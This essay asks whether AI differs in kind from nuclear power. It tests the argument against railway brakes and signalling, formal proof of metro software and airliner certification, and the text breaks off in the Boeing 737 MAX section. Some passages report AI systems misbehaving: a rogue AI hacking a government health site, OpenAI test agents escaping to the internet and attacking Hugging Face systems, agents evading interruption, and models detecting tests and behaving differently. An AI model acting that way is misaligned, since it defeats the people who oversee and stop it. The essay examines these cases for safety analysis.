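# Does AI differ in kind from nuclear power? Safety engineering and a technology with many uses

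## The argument that AI differs in kind from nuclear power

Nuclear power plants, airliners and railways can kill many people at once, and their engineers and regulators have spent decades developing practices that make such accidents rare. Some people want the companies that build advanced AI to adopt those practices. David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" before new models are released, as Chen reported in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026). Others reply that the comparison fails because AI is a different kind of thing from a reactor.

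In its fullest form the reply has four steps:

1. The safety measures in nuclear power serve only safety.
2. The civilian uses of nuclear technology are separable from its use in weapons.
3. Neither is true of AI. Work that makes an AI system safer often makes it more useful too, and one and the same system serves good ends and bad ones.
4. So the norms that made nuclear power safe cannot make AI safe.

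"Norms" here means all of the industry's working practices, including backup equipment, licences that an operator must hold before starting up, and reports on small mishaps.

Whether the reply is right matters because policymakers already reason from the nuclear case. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) finds the comparison throughout government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, and cites the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Most of this talk concerns the bomb, but the proposals for new agencies also draw on nuclear power. In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a counterpart for AI of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed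 a counterpart of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These proposals are quite different, because the American commission regulates the operation of nuclear plants to prevent accidents, while the IAEA's inspectors check that nobody is turning a civilian programme into a weapons programme.

### The terms

Nuclear engineers distinguish between three words that people use interchangeably in everyday English. Safety is protection against accidents, meaning harm nobody intended. For example, a spare pump keeps cooling water moving through a reactor when the main pump breaks. Security is protection against people who intend harm. It includes the fence and guards that keep a saboteur away from the pump. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which outsiders check that civilian material is not going into weapons, as when an IAEA inspector measures the uranium at a research reactor.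 Outside the field, "safeguards" has a broader meaning. *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) uses the phrase "layers of safeguards" in aviation and nuclear power to mean protective measures in general.

A technology is dual use if it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Nuclear fission is dual use because it can heat water for a turbine or destroy a city. A technology is general purpose if people use it across most of the economy, as they use electricity. In a chart comparing nuclear weapons technology with AI, Klyman and Piliero classify both as dual use but only AI as general purpose.

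Two further terms describe ways an AI system can do harm. Misuse is harm by a person who uses the system as a tool, such as a propagandist who uses a service built for writing business emails to write disinformation. Misalignment means the system itself pursues aims its developer or user did not intend. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), cites a case from Australia in which a rogue AI hacked a government healthcare website, and treats it as a firm losing control of its own model.

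Misuse fits fairly easily under security, but misalignment is harder to classify. It resembles an accident because no human wanted the harm, but it also resembles an attack because the system is choosing its steps to reach a goal. Nuclear engineering has separate professions for accidents and attacks, and it is not obvious which should handle a misaligned system.

### Two readings of "only safety"

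The claim that nuclear safety measures serve only safety could be about equipment or institutions. If it is about equipment, it means that devices that protect against accidents have no other value to the plant's owner. The containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, is a single-purpose safety measure in this sense, because it generates no electricity and an owner with no fear of accidents would not pay for one. If the claim is about institutions, it means that the regulator is responsible only for safety and so never has to weigh the risk of an accident against exports or the price of power.

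The institutional claim is false of the best-known nuclear institution, the IAEA, which both promotes nuclear technology and polices it. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, describe its creation in 1957 to promote the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Under its statute, the IAEA must promote nuclear energy and also ensure, as far as possible, that nuclear energy does not further military purposes.

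National regulators fit the claim better, but even a regulator whose statute mentions only safety can trade some of it for speed under pressure. The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) documents AI as one source of such pressure. Data centres need electricity soon, but a large conventional reactor often takes ten to twenty years to develop. This mismatch has led to efforts to speed up nuclear timelines, which in the institute's view raise serious concerns about safety and oversight.

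The institutional reading also has a more basic problem. Even if it were true of every nuclear regulator in the world, it would not show that AI differs in kind, because nothing about software prevents a legislature from creating an AI regulator whose only mandate is safety. An argument about AI itself, rather than about the laws countries have passed so far, has to rest on the equipment.

One advantage of protective equipment that has no other function is that an inspector can demand it without side effects. More containment does not make a reactor more powerful. Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow its developers' and users' intentions, also makes the model a better product, because it does what people ask. The company therefore has a commercial motive to do this work, while a reactor's owner has no such motive to add containment. But the same work may put a more capable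 system into more hands sooner, and an outsider who sees money going into it cannot easily tell how much is being spent on safety. So if AI does lack single-purpose safety measures, that is a real difference from nuclear power, but not obviously a difference for the worse.

### Where the line between uses falls

Klyman and Piliero defend the second and third steps. They accept that nuclear technology is dual use but argue that hard lines separate its peaceful and military forms. A country can run a power reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from the spent fuel. In their account, these two processes are part of bomb-making and have no peaceful purpose. American policy relies on this distinction. The United States pursues nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which the partner receives fuel for light-water reactors, the ordinary type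 of power reactor, and agrees not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors. A partner that keeps to those terms can generate electricity without taking the steps that lead to a weapon.

They write that no narrow capability or "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. A system that helps scientists synthesise new drug compounds could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on coordination failures, also argues that AI's peaceful and harmful uses cannot be separated, and lists this among the reasons countries will find AI harder to control than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons.

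The line between civilian and military nuclear technology is somewhat less sharp than Klyman and Piliero draw it, since centrifuges that enrich uranium for power plants can enrich it further for bombs. Still, civilian users stop enriching at a stage where weapon-makers continue, and inspectors can check that stage.

Their AI examples show that a single model can produce both welcome and dangerous results, but not that the two uses never require different steps. Someone who has obtained instructions for a neurotoxin still has to buy the ingredients and make it, which are physical acts that other people may notice. Disinformation is a harder case because the text the model produces is very nearly ready to use. Separability, the degree to which good and bad uses need different materials, equipment, skills or steps, may therefore vary a good deal from one use of AI to another. It is more useful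 to ask where good and bad uses separate than whether they do.

Klyman and Piliero themselves describe how one could distinguish between builders, rather than between uses. A bomb needs fissile material and a large AI model needs advanced chips, both of which are finite. Together, the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of the computing power such models require, so a government might have some say over who builds the most advanced systems. But this distinction is much less useful once a model exists. Anyone can copy a model that its developer has released openly. Even if the developer added guardrails, Klyman and Piliero say, a user can cheaply remove them by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on additional data.

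Gibbons makes a similar point about the release of AI models. The executives of the leading AI companies do not launch weapons, but they decide when to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. The harm comes later, when individuals use those models maliciously. Gibbons quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a general capability that can be improved. That seems right for both nuclear weapons and power plants, since utilities do not give their customers reactors.

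All of this concerns misuse and the spread of dangerous capability, and has very little to do with accidents. A reactor core overheats in the same way whether its fuel would be easy or impossible to turn into a bomb, and the operators need the spare pump in either case. If Klyman and Piliero are right about separability, nuclear safeguards will not transfer well to AI. Whether nuclear safety will transfer is a separate question, and the four-step argument moves from safeguards to safety without explanation.

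### From the differences to the conclusion

The published critics who come closest to the fourth step are also writing mostly about safeguards. Afina and Lewis explain that IAEA verification works because nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium, tritium and uranium enriched above 90 per cent. These materials give off measurable signatures, and routine inspections can detect even tiny traces of them. AI is software and leaves no comparable traces, so they conclude that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for it.

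AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the case on economic grounds. The non-proliferation regime is in essence an export cartel for nuclear materials, and a cartel works only while its members control something others can't get elsewhere. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips, but these have reached China through large-scale smuggling despite tight controls. Better algorithms can also make up for a shortage of chips.

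These critics all reject the nuclear model of control over who may have the technology, but they keep the older idea that somebody should examine a hazardous product before the public gets it. Afina and Lewis want something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with staged releases, robust audits and comprehensive risk assessments. The AI Frontiers commentary also names that agency, along with the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. Klyman and Piliero want companies to carry out rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before they deploy advanced systems, as laboratories do for dangerous biological research. The claim that engineering norms *cannot* make AI safe goes well beyond what these critics argue.

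The step from the differences to the conclusion also lacks a premise. The conclusion that nuclear norms must fail for AI follows only if those norms succeeded because the safety equipment had a single purpose and the uses were separable. That may be why they succeeded, but plants may instead be safe because designers assume that parts will break, operators report small faults before they grow, and a regulator can refuse a licence. If so, the first three steps could all be true and the conclusion false.

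Some writers accept the dual-use premise and recommend the norms anyway. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) calls AI inherently dual use and still prescribes third-party audits, incident reporting and safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Bhardwaj's case for learning from the nuclear industry does not rely on the disputed premises. Bhardwaj argues that the largest AI firms are hostages of one another, because one firm's recklessness can push the rest to follow, and that the nuclear industry shared much of that problem and managed to regulate itself. That lesson may be good or bad, but its merit does not depend on whether reactor safety devices also generate electricity.

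### Kind and degree

Writers on this subject often use strong words for differences of degree between AI and nuclear technology. The AI Frontiers commentary states that AI "differs so fundamentally" from nuclear technology that policy should not start from the comparison, and gives three grounds. The first two, that AI is much more widely applicable and that access to it is harder to restrict, are differences of degree. Only the third has the form of a difference in kind. A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old and crude one changes its standing, whereas AI gives an advantage that grows with performance. This third ground concerns military strategy, however, and has no bearing on how to prevent accidents.

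Dasdan's paper also mixes claims about kind with claims about degree. Its claims that AI's uses are inseparable and that verification is impossible sound like differences in kind, but its central thesis is that AI has the same structure as older coordination problems, with "amplified intensity", and it offers an index to measure the amplification. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* openly treats the difference as one of degree, mainly in how fast AI spreads.

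Critics of the comparison most readily cite AI's generality. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the scholarship, records the contrast between a narrow class of weapon and a technology with uses across the economy. But electricity is general too, so generality alone cannot make AI unique. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even transformative general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". It contrasts this view with the habit of treating AI as something like a separate species.

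A workable definition of a difference in kind has to start from safety practices, each of which depends on certain conditions. For a given practice, AI differs from nuclear power in degree if it meets those conditions less fully, so that the practice has to be stricter, faster or more expensive to have the same effect. It differs in kind if a condition is missing, so that more effort of the same sort would not help.

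Material accounting is a good example of a difference in kind. It works for uranium because uranium is a physical substance, so whatever has left one store must be somewhere else. A person who copies a model's files leaves the original where it was, and hiring ten times as many inspectors to count files would not change that. Incident reporting looks more like a difference of degree. Engineers can learn from other people's mishaps in both industries, but AI developers would need to share reports faster than power stations do, because a model may have millions of users and its makers may replace it within months. Chips fall somewhere between, since they are harder to control than plutonium but can still be counted.

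On this definition, AI might differ in kind from nuclear power with respect to one norm and only in degree with respect to another, so a single verdict on the whole technology would hide these differences. The definition also suggests how to test the argument. If engineers made an older technology safe even though its protective equipment had other functions, or even though nobody could separate its good uses from its bad ones, then the same feature cannot be what puts AI beyond the reach of safety engineering.

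### Three questions for every case

*Does the safety measure do anything besides safety?* This question applies to the first step of the argument, read as a claim about equipment. If the measure only improves safety, somebody usually has to compel the operator to pay for it. The operator may gladly pay for a measure that also does something else, and it then matters what else the money buys and whether that adds to the danger.

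Technologies differ in whether anyone can tell their beneficial uses from their harmful ones, and at what point. The difference may be visible early, in the raw material, or only late, in what a person does with the finished product. If it is visible early, a government can permit the good use and stop the bad one before much harm is possible. If it is visible only late, that work falls to whoever monitors how the product is used. A technology may have several points at which its uses can be told apart, or have such a point for some uses and none for others.

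The four-step argument leaves out whether the hazard adapts to the protection, which may be the best candidate for a true difference in kind. A saboteur will try another gate when the guards lock the first, but the heat in a reactor core does not search for gaps in the cooling system. Nuclear engineers already deal with both kinds of hazard, though in their experience the adaptive kind has always come from people rather than from the machine.

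*Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?* lists ten ways in which a superintelligent AI would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. It is part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book that warns against building such an AI. Several of the ten are differences of degree or circumstance, such as how fast companies are expanding. One is a difference in kind: nuclear weapons "don't make their own plans", and the scientists who build one need not fear that it will outgrow them and decide it doesn't want an owner. According to the page, AI could be easier to handle than a reactor in one respect, because its makers might choose how it thinks, whereas nobody chooses the laws of physics, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the idea of an AI with plans of its own, and much of the disagreement between the two camps is about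 whether AI would have them.

Whether AI differs in kind from nuclear power affects how much engineers can learn from testing. An engineer who opens and closes a relief valve ten thousand times on a bench learns how it will behave in the plant, because being tested does not change how the valve works. An AI system that could detect when it was being tested might pass every test and then behave differently in use.

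## Railways: brakes and signals

Railways are a good first test of the four-step argument because most of the equipment that protects a train also helps a railway carry more traffic. If safety engineering worked only where protective devices had no other function, it would have failed on the railways. One of the accidents that most influenced railway safety engineering happened in Ireland in 1889.

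### The accident at Armagh

On 12 June 1889 an excursion train carrying Sunday school children and other passengers left Armagh for Warrenpoint. Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* reproduces the report by Major-General C. S. Hutchinson, who investigated for the Board of Trade, the ministry then responsible for railways. The driver had expected 13 vehicles and found 15. He objected, then decided his engine could manage. It stalled about 200 metres short of the top of a long climb.

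Elliott, the chief clerk in charge, decided to take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten. The driver controlled the train's vacuum brake from the engine, but the brake was non-automatic, so it worked only while the pipe along the train was intact. When a porter disconnected the pipe to divide the train, the rear ten vehicles lost that brake. Only a hand brake in the last carriage and some stones under the wheels held them on the slope.

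The driver had to let the front part of the train roll back slightly to get it moving. It bumped the ten rear vehicles, the stones holding them gave way, and they ran down the hill. They travelled a mile and a half, reached perhaps 40 miles an hour, and hit the next passenger train, which had just left Armagh. By the time Hutchinson reported in July, 78 people had died, 22 of them aged 15 or under.

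Hutchinson repeated the climb with the same engine and a similar train. An experienced driver reached the top without difficulty, and the hand brake held the rear ten vehicles through a similar bump, with one stone at the front and none at the back. So the equipment was good enough if everyone used it properly. The company's rules for this situation required the guard of a heavy train to stay in his van until he was sure that his brake would hold, and required someone to walk back 1,200 yards to stop any following train. Elliott did not make sure that the staff followed either rule. Hutchinson concluded that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision, because it would have gripped the rear carriages as soon as the train separated.

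### Fail-safe design

A device is fail-safe if its failure leaves the system in a safe state, though it may break as often as any other device. A train is normally safe when it is standing still, so railway engineers arrange for broken parts to stop it. In George Westinghouse's automatic air brake, compressed air holds the brakes off and a drop in pressure applies them, as Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* explains. A burst pipe or a parted coupling therefore stops the train.

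Signal engineers use electric current in the same way. A weak current runs through the rails and holds a relay, an electrically operated switch, in the position that allows a green signal. When a train arrives, its wheels and axles divert the current, the relay drops and the signal turns red. The signal also turns red if a wire breaks or the battery runs down.

Block signalling separates trains by distance instead of time. Signalmen in contact by telegraph let a train into a section of the line only when the previous train has left it. The Armagh line had no block signalling, so the second train set off about 20 minutes after the first, while the first was standing on the hill ahead. Under block signalling, the second train would have waited at the platform, and Hutchinson thought far fewer people would have died.

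Interlocking connects signals to points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a signal in an interlocked system cannot show "proceed" until the points along the route are in the right position and locked there. The first interlocking systems, in the 1840s, were purely mechanical.

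All these devices existed before the accident, and the government had been recommending automatic brakes for years. Six days after the collision, an MP pointed out that the Board of Trade had urged the companies to act on brakes twelve years earlier. In July, another MP asked whether the company that ran the Armagh line used block signalling on only 23 of its 518 miles. Both remarks are in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

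The UK Parliament passed the *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* on 30 August, eleven weeks after the accident. The Act let the Board order any company to adopt block signalling, interlocking and continuous brakes, which work on every vehicle of a passenger train. The brakes had to come on automatically whenever anything interrupted their action, so the Act in effect required them to be fail-safe. It also let companies borrow to pay for the work.

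They also had to be in regular daily use. Regular use is an advantage of equipment with more than one function. A driver who brakes at every station tests the brake each time, whereas engineers have to arrange special tests for a device that operates only in emergencies.

### What else the equipment did

To run safely, a train must be able to stop within the stretch of line its driver knows is clear, so better brakes allow faster and longer trains. Block signalling lets a busy railway send the next train as soon as the section ahead is empty, instead of waiting for a fixed interval. It can also hold trains back, as it would have held the second train at Armagh.

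The commercial benefit was clearest on American freight railroads. Workers there stood between cars to couple them by hand and rode on top of moving trains to work the brakes. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993), a history by the US railway safety regulator, reports that one trainman in nine was injured in 1893 and one in 115 died. Around 1887, Westinghouse adapted his brake to long freight trains and Ely Janney developed an automatic coupler. According to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, this equipment raised productivity as well as safety, and the railroads began installing it after 1888. Safety alone gave them little reason to do so, since courts usually sided with employers and a worker's death cost a railroad perhaps $200.

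The railroads nevertheless opposed legislation, mainly on grounds of cost and efficiency. Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act in March 1893. It required automatic couplers on every car and enough power-braked cars in each train for the driver to control it without hand brakes. The deadline was January 1898, but the federal regulator granted extensions until August 1900. McDonald gives yearly casualties among trainmen coupling and uncoupling cars, from which one can work out the rates:

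| Year | Trainmen | Killed | Injured | Killed per 1,000 | Injured per 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 310 | 8,753 | 1.7 | 48.7 |
| 1897 | 161,397 | 147 | 4,698 | 0.9 | 29.1 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 188 | 3,803 | 1.0 | 19.9 |
| 1904 | 253,834 | 269 | 3,506 | 1.1 | 13.8 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 198 | 3,116 | 0.7 | 11.1 |

The injury rate fell by more than three-quarters. Much of the drop came before the original deadline, which fits Aldrich's account that railroads had already begun to buy the equipment. Deaths fell less steadily, and a trade journal of the time suggested that better reporting of accidents had hidden some of the improvement.

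These figures cover only coupling. The death rate for American trainmen from all causes, which Aldrich also gives, rose from 6.45 per thousand in 1895 to 7.35 in 1901. Deaths from coupling and braking fell over those years, so deaths from everything else must have risen by more than half. The railroads were busier and employed a third more trainmen, and Aldrich finds that safety also worsened during booms in later decades. The new equipment may have contributed by making heavier traffic possible, but we can't tell from the totals how much. As the first section discussed for alignment training, a measure that makes each operation safer can also lead to more operations. On the railways, this was a reason to regulate other hazards too, and Congress limited working hours in 1907.

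### Positive train control

Some railway equipment comes close to having a single purpose. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, positive train control automatically slows or stops a train that its crew is not operating safely. It does little for a crew already obeying the signals. Congress required it in 2008, shortly after a commuter train and a freight train collided at Chatsworth in Los Angeles. The mandate covered 41 railroads, according to AASHTO Journal's *PTC Technology in Place on Mandated Rail Lines*.

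Almost all the railroads needed two-year extensions to install positive train control. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019) put coverage at 87 per cent in June 2019. On 29 December 2020, two days before the final deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was running on all 57,536 route miles that the law covered. Luczak, in *100% PTC*, describes more than a decade of work by the railroads and their suppliers. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that accident investigators had said the technology could have prevented many fatal crashes.

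The contrast with the air brake fits the idea that operators buy profitable equipment more readily than equipment that only improves safety. This is weak evidence, though, because positive train control was also technically difficult. Each railroad's equipment had to work with the other railroads' equipment, and GAO reported problems with software and suppliers.

Paris introduced similar automatic train control in the 1970s because its metro needed more capacity, according to *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016), an account by an engineer at the city's transport operator. On the busy suburban line A, a system called SACEM was meant to raise the number of trains from 24 an hour to 30, or one every two minutes, which is close enough that they depend on the software to keep them apart.

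### Proving software correct

SACEM passed its validation tests, but trials on the line then revealed unsafe behaviour. Experts checked the program with mathematical proofs and found safety bugs that the tests had missed. Tests cover only a sample of situations, while a proof covers every situation that the mathematical model allows. The operator therefore required its supplier to use a proof-based technique called the B method for line 14, a driverless metro line that opened in 1998.

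Programmers who use the B method start with a precise statement of what the software must guarantee and add detail in steps until they have a working program. Each step generates proof obligations, small theorems that must be proved to show that the more detailed version keeps the guarantees of the previous one. The Line 14 software produced 27,800 proof obligations, ter Beek and colleagues report, and a computer proved more than 90 per cent of them without human help. The engineers then skipped the usual tests of individual safety-critical components and tested only the assembled system. Bonvoisin reported 18 years after the line opened that the software had never needed modification.

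This was possible because a metro line has few kinds of dangerous state. Two trains may be on the same stretch of track, a train may be going too fast, or points may move beneath a train. Engineers can define each of these by positions, speeds and equipment settings, and they only had to rule them out, not specify what makes a good journey. When information is missing, the software can respond safely by braking.

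Ter Beek and colleagues warn that a railway system can malfunction even if its software is provably correct, when the programmers made wrong assumptions about the hardware, the human operators or other software. For example, a train might take longer to stop on wet rails than the programmers assumed. Bonvoisin thought that engineers had almost mastered safety-critical software but were far from mastering whole railway systems.

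A general-purpose AI system lacks a statement to prove. Whether a model has helped someone commit a crime depends on what that person intends and later does, and neither is a quantity inside the system. Better theorem-proving would not supply the missing statement. By the test in the first section, this is a difference in kind for one norm, formal proof of the whole system.

Narrower proofs remain possible. A bank could prove that the software between an AI agent and its payment system never passes a large transfer without human approval. Train protection on line A works in much the same way. The engineers' proof covered the software that brakes when a driver goes too fast, but not the drivers themselves.

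### Stopping an AI system

Even for trains, stopping was not reliably safe until the brakes held by themselves and signals kept the next train away. The excursion train at Armagh was standing still when Elliott divided it, but it was on a slope and another train was due behind it.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares how people stop different machines. Anyone can stop an escalator with a button, but operators must shut down a process plant in a set order, and stopping one train affects the rest of a railway network. Perez places AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, in a further class because control over them is divided among many parties. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk AI system in a "safe state", but Perez notes that such rules rarely specify what a safe state is.

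For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to stopping the train is giving no answer. That is usually harmless, but not if the user needs to know how to treat a poisoning. An agent halfway through a task is harder to stop safely. If it has deleted an old database and not yet written the new one, stopping it leaves the owner with neither. A designer could work out safe stopping points for any particular task, as engineers do for a given plant, but a general-purpose system has no fixed list of tasks.

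It may also be unclear where to stop an AI system. In July 2026, Perez recounts, about 1,200 OpenAI agents under test found a way out to the internet, and 700 of them compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Hugging Face halted the attack but could not tell where it came from. OpenAI took four days to work out that its own agents were responsible. Anthropic had been able to stop two of its models completely in June, when the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them. It could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The stop was effective, but legitimate users did not regain full access until 1 July. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, can't withdraw the copies that other people are running.

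Some of the obstacles are legal rather than technical. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and in about 80 per cent nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, in most cases of informational or economic harm nobody had the authority to order it. A legislature can fix that, as Parliament did for brakes in 1889. In incidents involving agents or physical harm, the technical means to stop the system were more often missing.

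Developers could borrow the principle of the air brake. An agent needs passwords and network access to do anything outside its own computer. If these expired every few minutes unless a monitoring system renewed them, a broken monitor would halt the agent, much as a burst pipe halts a train. Nothing about AI rules this out, but Perez warns that a sufficiently capable agent may evade attempts to interrupt it, so the designer would need security methods as well as safety methods.

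### Trains that carried armies

Railways also carried armies, including the Prussian troops sent against France in 1870. An automatic brake protects a troop train as well as a Sunday school excursion. The 1889 Act covers brakes, signals, working hours and unpaid fares, but does not restrict what people may use trains for. Peaceful and military traffic used the same track, engines and signals, but this did not stop engineers from preventing runaways and collisions.

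Safety engineering can therefore reduce accidents even when a technology's uses cannot be separated. The comparison with railways is less reassuring about misuse, because moving an army by rail takes a government and the cooperation of many railway workers, while someone who wants to misuse an AI model may need only an account.

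## Aircraft: certification and hijacking

Stopping usually makes a train safe, but an airliner at 10,000 metres can't stop, so its designers have to make sure it can keep flying when some of its parts fail. They have become very good at this. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. But the methods behind this record don't stop people who want to crash the plane, as the hijackings of September 2001 showed.

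### The one-in-a-billion standard

Before a new type of airliner can carry passengers, a regulator has to certify its design. In the United States this is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer works out how each system could fail and classifies each failure by how bad its effects would be. The worse the effects, the rarer the failure has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, has five classes:

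| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest accepted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---:|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

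Designers must also assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however low its estimated probability of failure, and show that the failure would not be catastrophic. Several parts count as one if the manufacturer cannot show that they fail independently. For example, two pumps that share a power supply count as one part because losing the supply would stop both. Engineers call an event that disables several protective layers at once a common-cause failure.

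Bringing down an airliner therefore normally takes at least two independent failures, and engineers estimate the risk by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose a backup device has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having broken unnoticed, and the main device fails once in a million flight hours. Both will then be out of action about once in a billion hours. This works only if the two failures are unrelated, so the FAA asks manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as a burst tyre, a fire or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both devices.

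The figure of one in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They wanted Concorde to do better than that, so all its catastrophic system failures together had to happen less than once in ten million hours. Checking this total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred possible failures of this kind and required each to happen less than once in a billion hours.

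This derivation is a chain of rough estimates. The FAA has kept the number because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, rather than because of the derivation. It also warns that a calculated rate below one in a billion is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Why testing cannot show it

Suppose a device fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If engineers see no failures in T hours, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would have given that result less than a 5 per cent chance. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the hours observed.

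A thousand hours without a failure therefore shows only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To show that it is below one in a billion, engineers would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous operation. If an average airline flight lasts two hours, all the world's airlines would take nearly 40 years to fly that long, and they would all have to fly the same design.

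In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for flight software. They required a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter. Engineers would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000.

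They also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated that the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. The other is to have separate teams write the same program and let the versions vote. This makes the software reliable enough only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that only relatively modest reliability can be claimed for software on scientific grounds.

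Certification therefore relies mostly on analysis. Engineers know how metal fatigues and how often common parts fail, and they can combine these facts to estimate how often the whole system will fail. They can also cite the service record of similar equipment on other aircraft. Where software is too complex to test fully, the FAA accepts "development assurance", in which the manufacturer writes down every requirement and checks at each stage that the design meets it. The checks are stricter where a malfunction would be more dangerous. They make errors less likely, but engineers cannot use them to calculate a failure rate.

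AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers, because they can copy their product. A million copies of a model would accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. Testing a system faster than it runs in normal use also saves time. By Butler and Finelli's formula, a system that received one input a day would need only about 16 months of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second.

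But the statistics also require that the test inputs resemble real use, that someone can tell whether each output was acceptable, and that the system does not change. The first requirement is hard to meet for a general-purpose model, because users may ask for almost anything and some try to make it misbehave. It is easier to meet for driverless cars, which build up mileage on one kind of task. The third requirement is difficult for developers that replace their models every few months, because the count of test hours restarts with each new version.

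The analytical route is even harder for AI. An aircraft engineer can calculate what happens when a pump fails because people designed the pump to do a known job. A neural network acquires its internal parts in training, and nobody has a table of their functions and failure rates. Better understanding of these networks might change that, so this obstacle looks temporary.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months and killed 346 people. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018 with 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 with 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor led software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly.

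Boeing added MCAS because the larger engines on the MAX tended to pitch the nose up in some conditions. If a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. The aircraft had two of these sensors, and a false reading from either could trigger MCAS. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS acted more than 20 times in about six minutes.

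*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), identifies the assumption that failed. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and respond correctly. It therefore classified unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" instead of "catastrophic". The accepted rate for a major failure is ten thousand times higher than for a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures does not apply, so a design that depended on one sensor could pass.

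Boeing checked the assumption in a simulator, but the test was too easy. Its engineers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the false sensor reading that would cause this in real life. On the accident flights, the false reading also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

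The FAA's method makes this mistake easy to commit. The agency does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly, which in effect treats the probability of crew error as zero. The 2024 edition of the FAA's guide, published almost six years after the Lion Air crash, follows an instruction from Congress to put more emphasis on documenting failures and how long pilots take to respond to them.

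MCAS served both safety and sales, as the air brake did on railways. It made the aircraft handle better and helped Boeing fit bigger engines to an old design. It is a more complicated case because, unlike the air brake, it could do harm when it failed.

### How the MAX got through certification

The FAA authorises some of a manufacturer's own employees to check parts of a design on its behalf, so a Boeing engineer can confirm for the government that Boeing's work meets the rules.

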